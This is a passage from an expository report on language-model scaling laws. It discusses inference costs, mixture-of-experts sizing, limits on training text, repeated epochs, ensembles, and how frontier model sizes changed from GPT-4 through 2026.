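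Gopher's compute budget was far larger than those in Hoffmann's experiments, so this warning applies to every predicted loss for Gopher and Chinchilla. Comparing two ways of using the same compute is safer when independent fits agree on the result, as they do for Gopher.

### Adding the cost of running the model

Hoffmann and colleagues minimized the loss for a given training budget, but a developer with many users also pays for inference. Suppose that the model will process S tokens for its users over its lifetime, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Each costs about 2N operations, so the total is

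6ND + 2NS = 6N × (D + S/3)

Serving three tokens costs as much as training on one, but the served tokens teach the model nothing. The developer now wants the cheapest combination of N and D that reaches a chosen loss. If one varies N and D while holding the loss fixed, the total is lowest when

α × (parameter penalty) = β × (token penalty) × (1 + S/3D)

where α and β are the exponents for parameters and tokens. With no users, S is zero and the two sides balance as they did for Chinchilla. If the model will serve three times as many tokens as it trained on, the last factor is 2. The developer should then accept a parameter penalty about twice the token penalty, which means a smaller model trained on more text.

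*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses Hoffmann's original coefficients to calculate how expected use changes the best model size. If a developer wants the quality of a balanced 30-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens for users, training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text as the balanced model reaches the same predicted loss with 28% less total compute. The best choice changes much less when expected use is light. To match a balanced 7-billion-parameter model that will process only 100 billion tokens for users, it is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 18% more text.

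The calculation assumes that small models keep learning far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models, and saw no sign of the minimum size that some researchers had suspected, below which no amount of text would let a model catch up. Their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and larger ones were still improving at up to 1,000. But a scaling law fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios overestimated how much the additional text would help, so overtraining a small model to a given level of performance takes somewhat more training compute than the formula suggests.

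Long reasoning and asking a model the same question repeatedly both strengthen the case for small models, because they multiply the number of tokens generated per question. The compute a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one answer is enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to generate eight answers of the same length. If the large model is right 40% of the time and the small one 10%, the small model has a 57% chance of being right at least once in eight independent attempts. The correct answer then has to be picked out, which is easy for code with tests but hard for an essay.

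Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, built such repeated attempts into a scaling law. For a fixed inference budget, the best model was far smaller and trained on far more tokens per parameter than Hoffmann's law recommends. They then built heavily overtrained models, which beat balanced ones at the same inference budget, even after fine-tuning. However, all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the eight tasks were simple enough for models of that size. A small model may never find the answer to a hard problem, even with repeated attempts.

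### How Llama 3 8B reverses the Gopher result

Meta trained the Llama 3 family on 15 trillion tokens, according to Sardana and colleagues. The 8-billion-parameter version was therefore trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times Hoffmann's ratio. Training it took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than training Chinchilla did.

The table shows how much the two versions of Hoffmann's law predict the loss will fall, in nats, if a developer triples either the parameters or the tokens and keeps the other fixed. The calculation for Llama 3's largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, uses 15.6 trillion tokens.

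| Model | Tokens per parameter | Triple N, 2022 fit | Triple D, 2022 fit | Triple N, refit | Triple D, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.1 | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.016 | 0.044 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| Llama 3, 405B | 39 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 1,875 | 0.054 | 0.022 | 0.055 | 0.010 |

The 2022 advice is reversed for Llama 3 8B. Under the original law, tripling its parameters would lower predicted loss about two and a half times as much as tripling its tokens, and under the refit, about five times as much. A 24-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would have a predicted loss 0.055 nats lower, which is about twice the gap the refit predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla.

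The coefficients come from DeepMind's text and models, and Meta used different data and a different tokenizer, so the exact values are only a guide. The conclusion about whether parameters or tokens help each model more looks much safer. With the coefficients that Videau and colleagues fitted to their first collection of runs, extra tokens help Gopher about four times as much as extra parameters, and extra parameters help Llama 3 8B about four times as much as extra tokens. With the coefficients from their second collection, the factors are roughly 20 and 12. This pattern would be expected if parameters help more when there is more text. Sardana's finding about extreme ratios also suggests that the gain from tripling the tokens would be even smaller than the table shows.

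Tripling the tokens would also require 45 trillion tokens of fresh text. In Hoffmann's law, repeated text counts the same as fresh text. Bryant and Liu (2026) try to remove this limitation and two others in *Practical Scaling Laws*.

Meta's choice may still have been reasonable, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Under the refit, a balanced model with the same training compute would have about 81 billion parameters and a loss 0.054 nats lower, but it would need ten times as much compute to process each token. A fairer comparison is with a balanced model that only matches the 8-billion-parameter model's predicted loss, which would have about 34 billion parameters, train on 640 billion tokens, and need less than a fifth of the training compute. Llama 3 8B uses about 5.1 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP per token than that model, so it recovers its extra training compute after processing 11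 or 12 trillion tokens. That takes about three years at 10 billion tokens a day, or about four months at 100 billion.

By the same formula, 8 billion parameters would be the cheapest size for that loss only if users processed about 190 trillion tokens, or about 70 trillion under the original coefficients. Meta either expected that much use or had other reasons to want a small model. For instance, a model this size fits in the memory of far cheaper machines, and people who download it pay for inference themselves.

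The developer of Llama 3 8B gave up a worthwhile gain from more parameters because a larger model would have cost more to run. Models like this fit the prediction that developers would choose smaller models, but they are not evidence that size has stopped helping.

Czech and colleagues note that developers still often train the largest models near the compute-optimal ratio and overtrain mainly small and medium-sized ones. The original law predicts that the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 would have done better with more tokens, while the refit predicts it would have done better with more parameters, but the predicted gains are small either way.

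### Total and active parameters in mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so "three times larger" can refer to its total parameters or its active ones. For example, a model might have 400 billion parameters in total, with 20 billion active for each token. Adding experts until the total reaches 1.2 trillion would triple the memory it needs but hardly change its compute per token. Tripling the active parameters would roughly triple the compute per token, both in training and in use.

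Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained more than 670 mixture-of-experts models to find the best design for a given amount of training compute, C. They measured model size by compute per token, which is more accurate for these models than a parameter count. The best compute per token grew as C^0.54 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.46. With nine times the training compute, a developer should therefore use about 3.3 times the compute per token and 2.7 times the training tokens, which is close to Hoffmann's advice for dense models.

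The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter does not carry over. For a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, the optimum under the fitted law is about 31 billion training tokens and 3.3 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. A model that uses this much compute per token has at most 0.54 billion active parameters, so it gets at least 56 tokens per active parameter. If it has 20 total parameters for every active one, it gets only about three tokens per total parameter. This amount of text is optimal under the law fitted for such models, but Hoffmann's ratio would make it seem too little if applied to total parameters and too much if applied to active ones.

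Wan and colleagues also looked for the best ratio of total to active parameters. The loss rose sharply as this ratio approached one, which is the dense case, and was nearly flat between 18 and 25. The experiment did not test whether adding experts stops helping at a ratio of about 20, because every model had 288 experts with eight active at a time. The ratio could rise only if a larger share of the active parameters sat in the expert layers. The flat range therefore shows that developers have some freedom in dividing a model between experts and its other parts. The compute budgets were also small. The largest was 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a two-thousandth of Chinchilla's.

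One earlier study found diminishing returns beyond 256 experts. Another, by Jelassi and colleagues, found that adding experts improves memorization more than reasoning. If that holds for much larger models, tripling total parameters by adding experts would mostly increase knowledge, and a developer who wanted better reasoning would have to use more active parameters or longer answers.

Heavy use of a mixture-of-experts model is a reason to keep its active parameter count low, but a much weaker reason to limit its total parameter count, as long as the experts fit in memory. Developers can therefore respond to high demand by reducing active parameters while increasing total parameters, so forecasters of model size have to specify which count they mean.

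## What changes when training text runs short

The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter assumes that a developer can always find enough fresh text. If compute keeps growing after the text runs out, the developer has to use it to train on the same text again, add parameters, or train several models that work together.

### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the effective stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. People still cite that range two years later, for example 姚 (2026) in the Chinese newspaper article *大模型竞争进入下半场*.

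"Effective" means the figure excludes text too poor to train on and counts the rest more than once, because repeated training on the same text can still improve a model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that repetition multiplies the supply by two to five, so the 300 trillion tokens represent perhaps 60 to 150 trillion tokens of unique text.

The largest training sets are within a factor of ten of the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's list, which runs to August 2025, has Alibaba's Qwen3 at 36 trillion tokens and Meta's Llama 4 at 30 trillion. It also gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that figure looks like a back-calculation from the model's compute. Language-model training sets have grown 3.7-fold a year. At that pace, a set the size of Qwen3's in April 2025 would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2026. The largest sets have grown more slowly,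 though. Llama 3 had 15 trillion tokens a year before Qwen3, and at the rate of growth between those two models, training sets would reach 300 trillion in autumn 2027.

Text does not yet clearly limit the training of a balanced model. The largest training run listed on the reference page *Epoch AI*, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the stock of text is enough for a balanced run a hundred times larger, at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which they expected in 2028. If developers overtrain their models fivefold, the stock lasts only until 2027.

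Some kinds of text run out much earlier. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content. If usable text followed the same proportions, the effective stock of Chinese text would be about 4 trillion tokens, and a balanced model trained only on Chinese would use all of it with a hundredth of Grok 4's compute.

### What a second reading is worth

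One pass over a dataset is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. For the same compute, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as fresh text. After that, each pass helped less. To describe this, they replaced the token count in Hoffmann's law with an effective count:

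D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of passes after the first, and R* sets how fast repeats lose their value. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) refitted this formula to Muennighoff's runs and found an R* of 23.8. Under this fit, four passes count as 3.8 passes of fresh text, 16 as 12, and 64 as 23, and no number of passes can count for more than 24.8.

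The constant varies widely between experiments. In Lovelace's own runs, which used smaller models and different text, it was 7.75. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan et al.) shows that how many passes over the data are nearly as useful as new text depends on the dataset's size and distribution, so the figure of four does not hold for every dataset.

A more serious fault is that the formula can only level off. Real models eventually get worse, because they start to memorize the particular passages they keep seeing and predict new text less well. This is overfitting, and larger models do it sooner. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes. They let repeated tokens keep their full value and added a separate penalty for overfitting:

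L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + r))^β + P × r^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

With their fitted exponents, doubling the number of extra passes multiplies the overfitting penalty by 3.2, and tripling the parameters multiplies it by 4.4. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the two terms that depend on rereading work out as follows, in nats:

| Passes | Token penalty | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
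|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Eight passes are best, and sixteen are worse than four.

Lovelace and colleagues then used each law to choose a model for the same budget, and trained all three. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the results were:

| Law used to choose the model | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
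|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's, with repeats counted as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff's | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace's | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

With unlimited text, the 20-to-1 ratio would split this budget into 410 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens. Lovelace and colleagues had a sixteenth of that text, and their best model was more than five times larger. In two tests with smaller budgets, where only a twelfth and a sixteenth of the needed text was available, the best models were 2.4 and 3.4 times larger than the ratio would give. These are small experiments, but they are the most direct evidence that a shortage of text makes larger models worthwhile.

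Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended smaller models and more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues trace this recommendation to coefficients borrowed from DeepMind's runs. Those coefficients explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff's single-pass losses, while coefficients fitted to Muennighoff's own runs explained 99%. With the fitted coefficients, the older law also predicts that larger models and fewer passes work better.

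### Stronger weight decay and several models at once

Developers can also reduce overfitting by raising weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the data keep pushing it up, which makes it harder for a model to store individual passages. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut Lovelace's overfitting coefficient by about 70%. It also made single-pass training worse, so it helps only when text is scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that the best weight decay for scarce text was 30 times the usual value.

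Lovelace and colleagues held training text at 250 million unique tokens and doubled compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using their scaling law to choose the model for each budget. With the usual weight decay, perplexity got slightly worse, from 22.9 to 23.1, but with stronger weight decay it improved from 21.7 to 20.3.

Their coefficients can also be used to predict the effect of tripling the parameters of the 250-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, with the best number of passes for each size. With the usual weight decay, the predicted loss rises by 0.02 nats, which is within the error of the fit. With stronger weight decay, it falls by 0.05 nats.

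Bryant and Liu seem to contradict this. In their law, the best reachable loss for any fixed dataset rises once the model passes a certain size, even with unlimited compute. For MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, they found that the best size was around 250,000 parameters. But each of their fits assumes one fixed training recipe, including the weight decay. A developer who strengthens the weight decay as the model grows can increase the size at which the loss starts to rise, though nobody has shown that this eliminates the rise.

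Averaging the predictions of a group of models, called an ensemble, also helps against overfitting, since separately trained models make partly different mistakes. Suppose two models give the right token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.51 and 2.30, for a mean of 1.41. The average probability is 0.35, which has a loss of 1.05. Because the logarithm is concave, the averaged prediction never has a higher loss than the mean loss of the separate predictions.

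Small-scale experiments have found large gains in data efficiency. Kim and colleagues combined repeated passes, strong weight decay, larger models and ensembles on 200 million tokens. They estimate that with unlimited compute this recipe needs 5.17 times less data than their baseline. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model does from a billion.

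When training text is short, however, some of the evidence for adding parameters supports training more models rather than a larger one. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), four-model ensembles had a loss about 0.15 nats lower than single models with the same total number of parameters. Enlarging a single model helped much less. The fitted exponent implies that tripling its size lowers the part of the loss above the floor by less than 3%. *Scaling Theory for SlowRunning* also reports experiments in which adding models was a better use of compute than widening one. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) concludes that, beyond some scale, the larger of any two ensembles should perform better at equal budget, provided that the fitted laws still hold there.

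### Q Labs' law and the quadrillion-parameter model

In October 2026, researchers at Q Labs put these pieces into one law. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, present it as:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ

R is now the total number of passes, and M is the number of models in the ensemble. The first three terms are Hoffmann's, and the fourth is Lovelace's overfitting penalty. The fifth is the gain from averaging, which is zero for a single model and approaches a ceiling as M grows. If μ were 1, four models would give 75% of the possible gain and ten would give 90%.

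Some members of the ensemble come from separate training runs. Others are snapshots of one model, saved at different points in a single run while the learning rate rises and falls in one-epoch cycles, so they add no training compute. The researchers also fitted power laws for the best learning rate and weight decay, and found that the best weight decay rises steeply with both model size and the number of passes. Lovelace's law holds weight decay fixed, so at some point extra compute stops helping.

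With weight decay adjusted this way, the best number of parameters for a fixed dataset keeps growing with compute. For 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla ratio gives 250 billion parameters, while Q Labs' law at 10²⁹ FLOP gives about 1.75 quadrillion, nearly 7,000 times as many.

Much of that factor comes from comparing models trained with very different amounts of compute. Training 250 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the larger model, at 10²⁹ FLOP, uses about 13,000 times as much. With unlimited text, a developer following the Chinchilla ratio would spend 10²⁹ FLOP on a model with 29 trillion parameters, trained on about 580 trillion tokens. Q Labs' total is 60 times that parameter count, for a developer who has less than a hundredth of that text.

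The total of 1.75 quadrillion parameters also sums over the whole ensemble. Training that many parameters for one pass over 5 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so the budget covers only two passes. But Vegesna and colleagues have each model train for several passes. Most likely, the total counts several snapshots of the same run, so the number of parameters being trained at any time would be several times smaller.

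The experiments behind the law were far smaller. The researchers illustrate their weight-decay rule with three model sizes trained on 50 million tokens, one hundred-thousandth of 5 trillion. They checked their rules for learning rate and weight decay at 16 times the compute used for fitting, and came within 0.01 nats of the best loss. That is a good result for the training settings, but it does not test the recommended model size at anything like 10²⁹ FLOP. Lovelace's largest test used 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a three-billionth of that.

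The exponents do not carry over well even between small studies. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) tried an exponent for repetition that Lovelace and colleagues had fitted, and the average error on held-out runs doubled. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that a more flexible curve described repeated training more accurately than Lovelace's. The direction of Q Labs' result is believable, since several groups have found it independently, but the factor of 7,000 could easily be wrong by orders of magnitude.

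The best model size can keep growing even when the extra parameters reduce loss very little. Under Epoch AI's refit of Hoffmann's law, a 250-billion-parameter model trained once on 5 trillion tokens has a parameter penalty of 0.052 nats. Tripling the model removes 0.017 of that, and enlarging it tenfold removes 0.029. Any further growth, however large, can remove only the remaining 0.023. The calculation ignores repeated passes and ensembles, but it suggests that the first tripling reduces loss far more than any growth near a quadrillion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a toy model based on Hoffmann's law. With text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models brought gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in balanced training compute, and then the gains plateaued.

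Vegesna and colleagues have another reason to expect more. They count about 100 trillion synapses in a human brain and 200 million tokens in a person's experience of language. If each synapse counts as one parameter, that is 500,000 parameters per token, whereas the Chinchilla ratio is one parameter for every 20 tokens. The comparison is suggestive at best, because people also learn from everything they see and touch, and no one knows how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to.

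Running such an ensemble would be very expensive, because each token would take 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. On H100 chips at $4 an hour and half their peak speed, a million tokens would cost about $7,900, compared with $1.13 for a dense model with 250 billion parameters. One answer with 12,288 tokens of reasoning would cost nearly $100. At one byte per parameter, the ensemble would fill the memory of about 22,000 chips.

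A developer could instead distill the ensemble into a smaller model. Kim and colleagues did this with a student one eighth the size, which kept 83% of the gain from ensembling. At that ratio, a 1.75-quadrillion-parameter ensemble would still yield a student with about 220 trillion parameters, which would cost almost $1,000 per million tokens. Matching the cost of an ordinary model would take compression by a factor of thousands.

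### Ways to stretch the supply

Before building models like that, developers will look for more text. Better filtering has already added a lot. In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text existed and that developers would use them up by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could beat curated collections such as books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate fivefold. But filtering does not seem to let developers repeat text more times. When Lovelace and colleagues reran their experiments on a much more strictly filtered dataset, overfitting began after about the same number of passes, with a coefficient only 5% lower.

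Synthetic text, which a model writes or rewrites, can replace some of the repetition. Suppose a training run needs four times as many tokens as the original text contains. Without synthetic text, the model reads every passage four times. If rewrites make up half the run, it reads each original only twice. Under Lovelace's law, that would cut the overfitting penalty to about a sixth, but the borrowed exponent fits poorly in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, which is a reason to distrust the exact figure. A lower penalty also doesn't show how much new information the rewrites contain. As of 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data had reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. In those areas, a program can often check the result. 姚 warns that errors build up when models train repeatedly on unchecked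 output.

Companies also pay experts to produce data. 姚 describes how the New York cancer center Memorial Sloan Kettering and the data company Snorkel AI wrote eight rules for classifying patient records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labeled by hand. The resulting model identified patients' HER-2 status, which guides cancer treatment, with 93% accuracy. This approach works well for a single narrow task, but it is far from replacing trillions of tokens of general text.

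Images and video are plentiful, but there is little evidence that they can substitute for text. Villalobos and colleagues count an image or a second of video as roughly 30 tokens. By that measure, 930 million hours of video would supply 100 trillion tokens. The conversion measures only volume, and a second of video may teach a model much less about language or reasoning than 30 tokens of text. The researchers left other media out of their estimate partly because some kinds, such as astronomical data, had not proved useful for training language models.

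### When "too large" becomes "too small"

Gopher was too large because DeepMind had plenty of unused text. If DeepMind had owned only the 300 billion tokens it used for Gopher, Chinchilla would have needed almost five passes over them. Muennighoff's results suggest that repeating the text would have worked nearly as well as using fresh text. Lovelace's law gives no clear answer at this scale. Its simplest form predicts an overfitting penalty of 0.02 nats for Chinchilla, slightly less than Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher. Its four-parameter form, fitted to the same small runs, predicts a penalty of 0.17 nats, which would have made Gopher a much better choice.

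If four passes over the same text are as good as fresh text, a developer can keep to 20 tokens per parameter until a balanced model needs four times as many tokens as there are. Because balanced parameters and tokens grow together, a developer reaches this threshold at 16 times the compute needed to train a balanced model on all the text once. For 60 to 150 trillion unique tokens, the threshold is roughly 2 × 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, the largest runs will reach it between late 2027 and late 2028. Overtraining would make this happen sooner, and useful synthetic text would delay it. Models for mathematics, specialized code or less common languages can cross the threshold much sooner.

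Beyond that point, if the developer also strengthens weight decay, a model with the usual ratio of parameters to total training tokens is probably too small. In Lovelace's tests with 12 to 16 times less text than needed, the best models were about two to five times larger than the ratio implies. This increase is close to the doubling or tripling that forecasters dismissed in 2022, and far below a factor of 7,000.

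The larger model is still more expensive to run, so a developer with many users might train it mainly as a teacher and sell a smaller model distilled from it. Scarce text would then lead laboratories to train larger models without making the models people use any larger.

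## Model sizes and efficiency gains since 2022

Most developers have not run short of text yet, so the record since 2022 is mainly a test of the original forecast. Nardo expected model sizes to drop suddenly in April 2022 and then grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. Altman announced the end of giant models a year after the expected drop. The leading models became much smaller, but later than Nardo expected, and by 2026 developers were building very large ones again. The leading American laboratories keep their parameter counts secret, so much of this history rests on outside estimates, some of them poor.

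### The fall after GPT-4

At first the leading models kept growing. GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably has about 1.8 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as PaLM. OpenAI had little time to act on DeepMind's March 2022 advice. It finished training GPT-4 on August 8 of that year, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, a Chinese news report from August 2026.

GPT-4 fits the forecast better if one counts only active parameters, which is the count DeepMind's argument applies to. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* thinks GPT-4 uses roughly one in eight of its parameters for each token. That would be about 225 billion, less than half of PaLM's 540 billion.

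Epoch AI inferred the sizes of the next models from how fast and how cheaply companies sold their output. To produce a token, chips have to read the active parameters from memory and calculate with them, so a smaller model runs faster and costs less on the same hardware. In December 2024 the figures were:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second | Estimated total parameters |
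|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | – | 1.8 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to 55 | – |
| GPT-4o | $10 | 100 to 150 | 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | 400 billion |

Epoch AI modeled the cost of running GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. A model that comfortably exceeds 100 tokens per second at OpenAI's price has to be far smaller than GPT-4, probably around an eighth of its size. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain. With a very well optimized setup, Anthropic might have broken even at Sonnet's speed and price with a model as large as GPT-4, so the estimate that Sonnet is smaller depends on assuming that Anthropic charges well above cost.

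Models with published sizes are strong evidence of the fall in model size. The best open-weight models of late 2024 were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a broad index of benchmarks, with 4% to 7% of its estimated parameters.

Epoch AI attributes the fall in model sizes only partly to the 2022 switch from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's. Its other reasons come mostly from the success of ChatGPT and from new training methods. Demand grew so fast that running models became a large part of the total cost, which favors overtraining. Meta, for example, used far more compute to train Llama 3 70B than Llama 2 70B, without making it any larger. Developers also learned to distill large models into smaller ones. Reasoning models may write ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees, so they have to be fast. Developers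 who generate training text with a model can use more compute on each training token instead of on more parameters.

The forecast therefore got the direction right partly for reasons it did not give. It also underestimated the fall. Nardo's trend implies a typical model of about 175 billion parameters in December 2024. PaLM was about ten times the typical size in April 2022, and a flagship with the same lead in 2024 would have had nearly 2 trillion parameters. The actual flagships seem to have had 200 to 400 billion.

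### GPT-4.5, a test of a larger base model

The closest public test of a model two to three times larger came in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Kahn reports in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors* that outside experts thought the model could have as many as 4 or 5 trillion parameters. Two former employees said that OpenAI had planned to call it GPT-5, but it did not show the across-the-board improvement that people would have expected from a model with that name.

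GPT-4.5 clearly beat GPT-4o on several benchmarks, especially in general knowledge. OpenAI also reported fewer invented facts and more natural conversation. The gain was slight on problems in several languages. Many early users found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than reasoning models already on sale, including o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "a nothing burger". OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o and was unsure whether it would keep selling access to developers.

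Marcus was too harsh. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, using the method behind the ECI:

| Model | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o1, high reasoning setting | 2.28 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 2.65 |

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o equaled seven months of progress. Ho and colleagues also fitted a relation between this scale and the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. By that relation, GPT-4.5 could complete tasks about 3.3 times as long as GPT-4o could, and o1 could complete tasks about 6.6 times as long.

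It is less clear how much of the gain came from size. GPT-4o scored 0.17 higher than GPT-4 with perhaps an eighth of the parameters, so better methods and data more than made up for its smaller size. GPT-4.5 presumably benefited from those methods too, so its 0.49 lead over GPT-4 can't all be due to having two or three times the parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within 0.12 of GPT-4.5 at perhaps a tenth of the size.

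GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI went back to a smaller model and concentrated on post-training it, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model. A December 2024 forecast by Epoch AI looks about a year too early. It gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

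A larger base model was therefore not OpenAI's main path to capability gains in 2025. GPT-4.5 may still have been useful internally, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says there is some chance that OpenAI trained o3 partly on GPT-4.5's outputs.

### The return to larger models

The best evidence that models are growing again comes from China, where developers publish the sizes of their models. By April 2026, the open-weight models there included Kimi K2.5, with 1 trillion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion. These models have roughly ten times as many parameters as Mistral Large 2 had at the end of 2024.

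These models are very sparse mixtures of experts, however, so they have grown larger while taking less compute to run. The earlier Kimi K2 used about one in thirty of its parameters for each token. At that ratio, a model with a trillion parameters has about 33 billion active ones and needs roughly a quarter of the compute per token that Mistral Large 2 does.

OpenAI's statements suggest a renewed effort in pretraining but don't mention model size. In April 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called Spud, which became GPT-5.5, "a new base, as a new pre-train", according to the reference page *GPT 6*. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". It gives no parameter count, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* confirms that OpenAI has not disclosed one.

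GPT-6 Astra is rumored to have about 10 trillion parameters. 华尔街见闻 attributes the claim to posts on X and also reports that OpenAI was preparing an even larger model called Doug. It gives Spud's size as 4 trillion "tokens", apparently meaning parameters. The article's figures deserve little weight, because it also says that GPT-5.5 still uses a base from the GPT-4o era, which contradicts Brockman.

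If they were right, and if GPT-5.6 Sol shares Spud's base, the move from Sol to Astra would be another two- to threefold increase in size. OpenAI's results show uneven gains. Scores rose from 83.0% to 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and from 22.4% to 64.6% on a test of scientific work in a command line. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the score rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%. OpenAI also changed the reinforcement learning, so even a confirmed parameter count would not establish what caused these gains.

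Anthropic is no more forthcoming about model size. Leaked material described in TBPN Digest's *Anthropic's leaked Mythos model described as step change in AI capabilities* (2026) places Mythos in a series "designed to be larger and more intelligent" than Opus, then Anthropic's top line. The digest also expected prices to rise tenfold. Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos, launched at only twice the price of Opus, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It was still Anthropic's most expensive release. Anthropic argues that customers may pay less per task because the model does better work.

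A higher price suggests a larger model but doesn't prove it. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for Astra, five times as much as for GPT-4o in 2024 and slightly less than for the original GPT-4. Since chips now do the same work for less money than when GPT-4 was released, Astra could be several times GPT-4's size at this price, but it could also be a smaller model with a large profit margin.

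The memory of the machines gives a better idea of how large models can be. The blogger Vladimir Nesov calculates in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* how large a model can be if it has to run at up to 80 tokens per second. Each token must pass through every group of closely linked chips that holds part of the model, so splitting the model across too many groups slows it down. Two of the Nvidia racks introduced in 2025, with about 14 terabytes of memory each, can together hold about 28 trillion parameters if the parameters fill half the memory and take up half a byte each. The same reasoning gives only 1.1 to 1.3 trillion for the chips of 2023 and 2024.

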